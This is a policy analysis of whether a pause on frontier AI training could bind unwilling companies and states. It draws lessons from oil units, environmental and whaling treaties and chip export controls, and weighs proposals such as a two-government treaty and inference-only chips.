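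Oil companies failed to agree mostly because they couldn't settle the shares. A unit fixes each leaseholder's share permanently, since nobody can later tell whose land the oil came from. Once companies have drilled, each knows more about its own wells than its neighbours do and suspects that the common estimates undervalue them. In the Prentice field in west Texas, the companies' estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay a unit for nine years.

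On federal land, companies usually formed the unit before they found oil. Nobody knew which lease was best, so they could share costs and proceeds by acreage. The government also offered rewards for joining. Leases in a unit lasted as long as the unit did and did not count towards the legal limit on how much land a company could lease. Timing seems to have mattered more than the power to compel. On older federal fields where drilling had already begun, negotiations stalled much as they did in Texas, even though the same rewards were available.

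AI developers are past the equivalent of the oil exploration stage, because they already know roughly who leads. An agreement that froze their positions today would favour some over others, so each would argue about the terms. But nobody knows whose model will next show a dangerous capability, so developers might more readily accept a rule that stops everyone if a model fails a future test than one that stops everyone now.

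The companies that refuse a private deal may also oppose a law that would force them into it. Small Texas producers benefited from state rules that let them drill more wells per acre than large companies could. One acre in the town of Kilgore had 27 producing wells. For 26 years, these producers helped block every attempt at a compulsory law. Oklahoma had fewer small producers, but they still won an exemption for old fields, and opponents tried to repeal the law in 1947. The federal government met no recorded opposition. Few small companies leased federal land, and the government, as landowner, received a share of the extra revenue.

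Compulsion can also harm those it binds. According to Smith and Libecap (2000), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, some oil fields may have no plan for running the field as a single unit that leaves every owner at least as well off as it would be without one. A regulator that forces a unit on the owners in such a field makes at least one of them worse off. A mandatory pause could likewise harm an AI start-up that would otherwise have overtaken the leaders.

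### Which conditions a pause would meet

Each binding arrangement needed an authority with power over every party that mattered and a way to identify those parties. It usually also needed a gain for them to share. The next table compares these arrangements with a pause.

| | Power over everyone | Identifiable actors | A gain to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bankruptcy stay** | A federal court controls the debtor's property | Creditors file claims | The money saved by avoiding a breakup |
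| **Collective action clauses** | The courts whose law governs the bond | The clause binds whoever holds the bond | The payments the country can still afford |
| **US derivatives rule** | Regulators control the banks that investors need | A short list of the largest banks | Little, except contracts that keep paying |
| **Oil units** | A state or the federal government | Leaseholders on a map | Extra oil and fewer wells |
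| **National AI pause** | Courts and regulators, within the country | A few companies with very large data centres | Lower risk, which no company can sell |
| **International AI pause** | No single authority | Most of the leading states and companies | Lower risk, unless members add payments |

A national pause would meet the first two conditions fairly well, at least while frontier training needs so much equipment, but it would do worse on the third. A leaseholder who joins a unit is paid from the oil it saves. A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe for every developer, including any that keeps training, and nobody can offer a reluctant company a larger share of that benefit. Legislators could compensate paused developers or guarantee them access to computing power afterwards. The Texas producers' long resistance suggests that a statute might not pass without such offers.

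No authority could bind an unwilling state to an international pause. Collective action clauses suggest a partial substitute, in which governments agree in advance that a large majority can decide when a pause begins. This would prevent one member from blocking a decision, but it would not bind a government that had never accepted the voting rule, just as Greek legislation did not bind investors who held Greece's foreign-law bonds.

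Even the bankruptcy stay is harder to enforce abroad. Under US law it covers the debtor's property anywhere in the world, and a bank with offices in New York will usually obey it. But a foreign creditor with no business in the United States can seize a warehouse the debtor owns in the creditor's country, and a US court may have little power to punish it.

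## Treaties with and without measures against non-parties

A treaty can't bind a state that never signed it, but its members can make staying out expensive, for instance by refusing to trade with outsiders or by taxing their goods. Governments have made environmental treaties both with and without such measures. In another case, the United States used trade sanctions to back a UN resolution that had no legal force. Comparing these cases helps show how much of a treaty's success comes from its being binding.

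### Why a treaty must pay for each member

States are free to stay out of an environmental treaty or to leave it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore concludes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each state does better inside it than outside.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Ten identical countries share one atmosphere. Cutting pollution by q units costs a country q²/2, and each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country. A country outside a treaty cuts 1 unit, because cutting further would cost it more than it would gain. If m countries form a treaty and maximise their joint welfare, each cuts m units, because each unit benefits all m members. Each member then gets a net benefit of m²/2 + 10 − m, and each outsider gets m² + 9.5 − m.

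| Members | Total cut | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty, each country gets 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each gets 50, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine keep cooperating. Only treaties with two or three members are stable, whether there are ten countries or 190. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds the same limit and calls it the "small coalition paradox".

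The nine could threaten to stop cutting pollution if the tenth left, but this would hurt them too. Nordhaus therefore prefers external penalties, which take away something the country values for other reasons, such as access to markets. In the example, an external penalty worth more than 31.5 would keep the tenth country in the treaty.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, sets three conditions for a treaty. It must solve the participation problem, solve the compliance problem, and still require substantial change. Meeting one condition often makes another harder to meet. For instance, if negotiators add harsh penalties for breaches, governments may insist on weaker targets. In a model by the economist David McEvoy, costly enforcement makes agreements worthwhile in fewer situations, but those that form have more members.

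The World Trade Organization (WTO) meets all three of Barrett's conditions reasonably well. In 2002, the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and a WTO panel ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. He had little reason to leave the WTO instead, because the United States would have risked losing the low trade barriers that come with membership.

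### A club with a tariff around it

Nordhaus proposes a "climate club" that uses trade in this way. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into each product because its main purpose is to get countries to join.

In his first example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, all other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are the country's net gains in billions of dollars a year.

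| | United States stays out | United States joins | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff on non-members, the United States does better by staying out, because it benefits from other countries' cuts anyway. With the tariff, it loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out, and gains $36.7 billion if it joins because it can tax the remaining non-members. If every country joined, the $36.7 billion gain would disappear, and only the threat of the tariff would keep members in.

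Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought full or nearly full participation. At $50, a tariff of at least 5 per cent achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not persuade every region to join, and with medium tariffs the average carbon price worldwide was lower than under the $50 target.

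The climate club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target price, while the tariff costs an outsider the same at any target price. The leading states would have to give up a great deal under a treaty that stopped all frontier AI training, so a tariff of a few per cent would probably not persuade them to join.

Nordhaus also assumes that countries would amend trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders would not retaliate. Governments often do retaliate, as China did on the same day in July 2018 that the United States imposed 25 per cent tariffs on some Chinese goods. Barrett adds that a severe penalty is less credible than a mild one, and that a penalty backing an unfair treaty could start a trade war.

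The model also leaves out sudden catastrophes. Nordhaus notes that if crossing some threshold would ruin everyone, a group of countries just staying below it might hold together because no member would dare to leave. He thinks the group could still break down if several countries changed course at once. AI could have such a threshold, but the members would have to agree roughly where it was.

### A trade ban and a fund

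Real agreements have combined legal force and penalties in different ways.

| Agreement | Binding in law? | Cost of staying out | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | No trade with members in the banned chemicals | Every state joined |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Yes | None | The United States stayed out and Canada left |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Yes, except for states that objected | None in the treaty, but US threats over fishing rights | Most whaling ended; Norway, Iceland and Japan later resumed |
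| UN driftnet moratorium, 1991 | No | US bans on imports | The main fleets stopped |

The Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their CFC use, and later amendments required them to end it. Poorer countries also had to end their use but had more time to do so.

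The treaty bans members from trading with non-members in these chemicals and in products that contain them. Barrett argues that the threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without the ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to members. He says the ban never had to be imposed.

Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank with each new member, until staying out made little sense. India at first resisted joining because it planned to make and use more CFCs. In 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' compliance costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007. By 2009, every member of the United Nations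 had joined the treaty. The trade ban and the fund began within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each did to increase membership.

Other conditions favoured the treaty. Ozone loss harms every country, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. A training pause would offer AI developers no comparable new market.

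### The return of CFC-11

In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China.

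The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase. The other members didn't need to cut off trade with China.

The treaty's legal force probably did help here. China had outlawed CFC-11 production because it joined the treaty, so officials had a law to enforce once the breach became public, and the offenders seem to have been companies rather than the state. But the illegal production went on for about five years before scientists exposed it. They caught it because CFC-11 escapes into the air and drifts across borders.

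### Binding targets that a country could leave

The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding limits on greenhouse gases for industrial countries, requiring an average cut of about 5 per cent for 2008–12. The United States signed but never ratified it. Developing countries joined because the treaty didn't require them to cut anything, and Russia had a limit well above its emissions. Canada ratified it, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target. It withdrew in 2011, before anyone could formally find it in breach.

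Kyoto's main penalty was weak even for members. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its own consent, so it could demand a looser one to offset the penalty. It could also exceed the new limit and carry the shortfall forward again. Members could suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but that would have changed the price of permits and hurt some members that had complied.

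Nordhaus said of Kyoto that "there were no penalties for dropping out", in a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). When he started his model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, cooperation collapsed in every simulation. In Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), he calls both Kyoto and the Paris Agreement "voluntary arrangements". Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but he is describing the incentives, since a country could avoid those targets without penalty.

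Kyoto also shows a danger of making a treaty wait for enough members, since the countries it needs can demand better terms in return for joining. The treaty needed ratification by industrial countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. Once the United States pulled out, it could hardly reach that threshold without Japan, and both Japan and Canada insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. The earlier example of a threshold pledge left out this kind of bargaining, because a developer could only accept or refuse.

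### Whalers with a right to object

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, the body set up by the 1946 whaling treaty, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. A three-quarters majority can change the rules for every member except those whose governments object within a set time.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan was legally free to continue whaling, but US law allowed the government to cut the fishing rights of countries that undermined whale conservation. Japan caught a lot of fish in American waters, so it agreed to withdraw its objection and stop commercial whaling by 1988. The threat soon weakened because American boats were taking over those fishing grounds, leaving little for the United States to withhold. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, President Clinton decided against sanctions.

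Japan kept killing whales under the whaling treaty's exception for scientific research. Australia brought a case against Japan at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify. Japan cancelled the programme, began another with a smaller catch the following year, and left the treaty in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Iceland had left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that let it hunt commercially.

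The moratorium still ended most commercial whaling, although several species had already become too scarce to be worth hunting. Because it was legally binding, Australia could bring a case, and the ruling had some effect. But countries could object or leave, so the treaty restrained the most determined whalers only as long as they chose to stay or feared losing something else.

### Driftnets and a resolution without legal force

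A driftnet hangs in the water like a curtain and catches whatever swims into it, including dolphins, seabirds and turtles. In the 1980s, hundreds of boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the North Pacific with driftnets up to about 50 kilometres long. In December 1991, the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by the end of 1992. The resolution was a recommendation, so no country had a legal duty to comply.

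The penalty came from the United States, which had already threatened South Korea and Taiwan with trade restrictions. Japan had announced in November 1991, under American pressure, that it would stop driftnet fishing. In 1992, Congress passed a law closing American ports to driftnet boats. If talks with a boat's government failed, the president had to ban imports of that country's fish and fishing equipment, and could extend the ban to other goods. The three large fleets stopped on schedule, although some boats continued illegally. The threat of losing access to the American market applied even to Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations and could not have joined a UN treaty.

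A binding rule on similar nets had less effect. The European Union banned its boats from using driftnets longer than 2.5 kilometres, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that fishermen in the Mediterranean widely ignored the ban. The comparison is imperfect, because many small boats in a crowded sea are harder to police than a few ocean-going fleets.

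The four cases suggest that legal force is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. The driftnet fleets obeyed a recommendation because ignoring it would have had serious consequences, whereas Canada left a binding treaty because it faced few consequences for doing so. Japan even gave up hunting that the whaling treaty allowed.

A legal text can still help members organise penalties. The Montreal Protocol required every member to apply the trade ban, so no government had to decide alone whether to offend an outsider. The driftnet fleets had one dominant customer that was willing to impose sanctions alone, and the UN resolution gave it a widely accepted standard to enforce. If the holdout were the United States, as it was with Kyoto, few governments would be strong enough to do the same.

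### What 224 studies found

Four famous cases could easily mislead. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for every study that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that about 82 gave enough detail to pool.

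The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. For example, an estimated 6 per cent rise in trade with a standard error of 2 percentage points has a Z of 3. The team then averaged these scores for each policy field and each feature of treaty design.

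*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for governments. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with success was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater success. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better.

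The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team planned the comparison of enforcement mechanisms before seeing the results. This makes it less likely that they tested many treaty features and reported only the one that showed an effect.

The finding is a correlation. Governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. A Z-statistic also depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so a small effect in a huge sample can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Some fields had too little good research to tell whether treaties worked. Sanctions and expulsion punish members, so the review gives only indirect support for penalties on outsiders.

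The studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, when most of its duties become binding. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal process that follows. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty's own effect would be smaller than estimated, whichever date is used.

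### Whether good compliance means much

States usually keep their treaties. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or unexpected events. They argued that openness, technical help and ways of settling disputes work better than punishment, because punishment is costly and can damage future cooperation.

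Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what it shows, because governments choose which treaties to sign and may avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. They compare this to a school board member who tests whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras by counting mistakes at concerts. She finds no more than in a district with full rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

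They say we need to know each treaty's depth to compare treaties fairly, meaning how far each requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each gains by cheating, and the other responds by suspending the deal for a time. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the suspension lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

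The Kyoto Protocol fits this argument well. All 36 countries that stayed in and had targets for 2008–12 met them, nine by buying credits, yet global emissions kept rising. A pause on frontier training would be a deep agreement for the few states able to do such training, so the average compliance rate for treaties is a poor guide to how well they would comply. It would be shallow for most other states, which have no frontier training to stop, so their signatures would show little.

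Downs and colleagues apply the same objection to the Montreal Protocol. They cite research suggesting that producers were ready to make the early CFC cuts voluntarily, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Downs and colleagues also wrote in 1996, long before developing countries had to stop using CFCs in 2010. The later illegal production of CFC-11 suggests that compliance still cost some companies money, and that the treaty therefore required more of them than they would have done anyway.

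The selection objection doesn't prove that deep agreements always need enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made large cuts without provisions for punishing breaches, though they think the Soviet Union's transformation explains much of this. New technology, lower costs or changed beliefs can also make restraint attractive.

The history of oil pollution from ships avoids some of the selection problem, because governments kept the same aim but changed how they enforced it. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where almost nobody could catch them. Actual discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to have separate ballast-water tanks, which inspectors could see in port. Ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right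 certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive. Members must also apply the rules to ships from countries outside the treaty, so shipowners can't escape them by registering tankers there.

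## How an AI agreement could reach countries that do not join

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 35, a state outside the treaty takes on a duty only by accepting it expressly in writing. A treaty's rule can become customary law, which binds states generally, but this usually takes years of consistent practice. Even then, a state that objected from the start can remain exempt.

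The UN Security Council could order a halt to frontier training even in countries that do not join an AI agreement, because every UN member agrees to obey the Council's binding decisions. In 2004, the Council ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto an order to halt training, to protect themselves or an ally.

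Countries that agreed to a pause would therefore need other ways to influence the rest. They could make joining worth more than staying out, as the Montreal Protocol did with its fund and trade ban, or they could control the chips that outsiders need for training.

### How long a lead lasts

An outsider can undo a pause only if it can reach the frontier while the members wait. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has already developed:

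monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × capability gap

On Gan's scale, capability rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period described earlier. When the leader is at 0, the follower is at about −0.058. Diffusion from the leader then adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. If the leader halts then, the follower has less to learn from it each month. The follower relies increasingly on its own research, which starts slowly but grows with its computing power, and it catches up after 12 months.

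Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example, then chose the strength of research and diffusion to reproduce them. His model therefore explains how a six-month lag could take a year to close, but isn't evidence that it would. It is more useful for showing what changes the catch-up time. In the model, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months if it had the leader's compute, and in about 20 months if it could learn nothing from the leader. This suggests that chip controls and better security can lengthen a pause.

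ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. If American companies held back finished models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. These arguments are about slowdowns and delayed releases. If American companies stopped completely, China would still have less to copy, but any progress it made would narrow the gap.

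Some rules that slow only domestic companies can make the world less safe. Gan examines a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before companies may use a new model for research. The delay resembles the waiting period that Amodei wants from Congress. Both rules reduce the chance of a catastrophe in the leading country. But if the follower keeps racing, they raise the overall chance of a catastrophe, because they slow the leader most near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research spreads the delay more evenly. In the calibration, Gan assumes that safety research adds to knowledge only half as fast in the follower country as in the leader. If the follower were equally careful, its catching up would probably add less danger.

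### A treaty led by two governments

A pause by the United States and China would leave other countries free to train frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would last until developers can safely build AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. The institute considers such AI an extinction risk.

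The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters could train on only about 1.7 trillion tokens. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute, and California's SB 53 applies only to runs more than 100 times larger than the 10²⁴ limit.

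To enforce the limits, members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 unmonitored chips could pass 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

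Better algorithms would let developers do more with the permitted compute, so the draft also restricts research that advances superintelligence or would help people evade the checks. Members would enforce these restrictions through their own laws and use interviews and whistleblowers to uncover violations. The research restrictions are the hardest part of the agreement to extend to countries that do not join, because members can refuse to ship chips to a laboratory abroad but can't stop it from discovering more efficient ways to train.

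Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the United States and China lead. Members could offer these countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would refuse to export AI chips, or the inputs for making them, to outsiders, and could add sanctions and visa bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals, reports that members would also deny outsiders access to rented computing. If these measures failed, members would disrupt dangerous projects.

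The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the treaty, though they could admit others. A small council can change a threshold quickly when technology improves. But for every other country, joining would mean accepting limits that two governments can tighten, which gives a proud or suspicious government a reason to stay out. The costs listed in the draft include the loss of the American lead, damage to industry and the risk that inspectors learn secrets. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

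### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that relies less on the consent of each user. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in an article for Mint. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models, for example to answer a user's question.

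Inference does not need the operations that correct a model's parameters during training, so a chip that restricts those operations can be good at inference and nearly useless for training. In one version of this inference-only chip, the manufacturer builds an approved model's parameters permanently into the circuits, so nobody can adjust them. Such chips already exist, but few customers want one because it will be obsolete when the next model arrives, a drawback that a long pause would remove.

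The change would take place in stages:

1. Governments register existing training-capable chips and check that their owners are not using them for frontier training.
2. Factories stop making training-capable chips and switch to inference-only ones.
3. As the new chips become plentiful, owners retire the old ones.
4. The pause continues for about ten years, possibly with a few internationally run research centres where scientists can still use training-capable chips openly.

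A country that did not join would have no legal duty to stop training frontier models, but the only new AI chips it could buy would be unable to train them. It could still make money with those chips, so it would have less reason to develop its own chips than under an ordinary export ban.

The plan nevertheless assumes that both the United States and China want to pause if each can confirm that the other has stopped. Fithian told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that controls could slow either country considerably if it refused, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

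Stricter versions would restrict chips to running approved models. This is straightforward when a model is built into the circuits, but harder on a chip that can run different models. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that most schemes for enforcing rules inside a chip are still policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

### Where the supply could leak

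Both plans depend on a few suppliers. Under the Scher draft, members would track every chip these suppliers help make and keep it from non-members. The hardwired pause would stop the suppliers from making most of these chips.

| What training needs | Who controls it | How control could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, using mirrors from Zeiss in Germany | Existing machines keep working, and China could develop its own |
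| Advanced processors and their packaging | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC also makes phone chips, so inspectors must tell them apart; war could stop production |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | A supplier's government could leave the agreement, or a new manufacturer could enter the market |
| Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz | A few countries, chiefly China for rare earths | China could withhold supplies from the others |
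| Chips already in use | Companies and governments in many countries | Owners could hide them or refuse to register them |

A country outside the agreement would struggle to replace these suppliers quickly. One of ASML's machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China, which has tried hardest to build its own complete supply chain, can make only the second-best type of machine and still imports some components. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) adds that demand already exceeds supply and that new factories take years to build, which strengthens the US position. But a pause of ten years or more would give an excluded country that long to build its own factories.

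Suppliers' governments also have to keep their chip controls steady. Controls that change with each administration exert less pressure, because an outsider that expects the next reversal can wait for it. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Biden administration tightened chip controls on China each year after October 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew a worldwide licensing rule in May 2025 and relaxed some restrictions that December. The United States tightened them again in November 2026.

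Chips already in use are a more immediate problem than new factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China and another 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Fithian told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. But a Chinese programme wouldn't need to match OpenAI's total. Even if China's chips were on average only a quarter as powerful as those that trained Astra, it would have enough for a similar run. The programme would have to take chips from many companies that use them for other work, which would be costly and hard to hide. A halt in chip production would therefore limit how far a country outside the agreement could go beyond today's frontier,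 but it might not stop that country from reaching the frontier.

Smugglers already move chips past export controls. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an October 2026 indictment accusing the owner of a Californian server business of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of equipment to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The paper also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At the H100 price above, that would buy about 32,000 chips, so a year of smuggling at that rate could supply roughly as many chips as Astra used, though weaker ones. The hardwired pause would be less vulnerable to smuggling than export controls are, because smugglers would have no new training-capable chips to buy and would have to take old ones from registered owners.

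Better training methods would weaken the supply controls even if nobody smuggled anything. If the computing needed to match Astra halved every year, a training run that takes 100,000 of today's chips would take 12,500 of them after three years and about 100 after ten. An outsider with 100 chips would only have reproduced a ten-year-old model, but many more countries and companies could do that, and some might have enough chips to go further. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept in Mint that the length of a feasible pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Unlike the Scher draft, their summary doesn't propose restricting research.

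A country could also get more from a model without training it again. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a developer can raise a smaller model's performance to frontier level by letting it attempt a problem many times, reason for longer or use additional software tools. These methods all use inference, so a plan that supplies the world with cheap inference chips would make them easier to use. Approving each model would help only if the test measured what the model could do with the computing power those chips provide.

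### Outsiders who resist

Critics doubt that determined governments would obey an agreement. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers, and argues that four more countries have since acquired nuclear weapons. It credits American promises to defend allies, more than the treaty, with keeping other countries from doing the same.

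Three of those four (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty, so they illustrate the consent rule. But four in more than half a century is far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The point about American protection also supports offering outsiders something valuable, as the Scher draft would.

Nuclear exporters have tried to control supply as well. In 1974, India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common restrictions. Pakistan still obtained centrifuge designs and parts through the engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Supply controls rarely stop a determined state for good, but they can delay it for years, which would be useful during a temporary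 pause.

Coercion could also lead to war. A country denied chips keeps everything it already has, but it may still retaliate. In 2025, China restricted rare earth exports during its trade dispute with the United States. If China stayed outside an agreement that cut off its chips, it would have less to lose from a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. Either would stop TSMC from supplying everyone else.

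Disrupting a project inside an unwilling country is far more dangerous, because it would involve sabotage or an attack. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack that would justify self-defence. Force can also backfire. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and many historians think the bombing drove Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. A coalition could hardly risk bombing a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia.

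Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestrained race could itself cause a war, since a country might strike first if it feared that a rival's AI would soon make its own nuclear deterrent useless. They also regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk that high may accept some risk of conflict to enforce a pause, while someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would see the attack on a data centre as the greater danger. Both could support limits on chip exports even if they disagree about the use of force.

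### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

Each plan assumes that two governments already want to stop, but neither has said so. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, and he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

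Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, argues that people use dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks and that American developers must stay at the frontier to defend against these attacks. This is a serious objection to an American pause while China continues, because the attackers' models would keep improving while the defenders' models did not. It is a weaker objection to a joint pause, which would also stop new training runs from improving the attackers' models.

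China's stated position supports international rules but conflicts with the methods of both plans. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for risk testing and for AI to remain under human control, but opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. China was a target of American chip controls when it wrote this, and it might think differently if it ran the controls jointly. But it would then be asking other countries to accept what it had condemned. In 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, partly to help poorer countries share in the technology. Neither proposal includes a limit on training.

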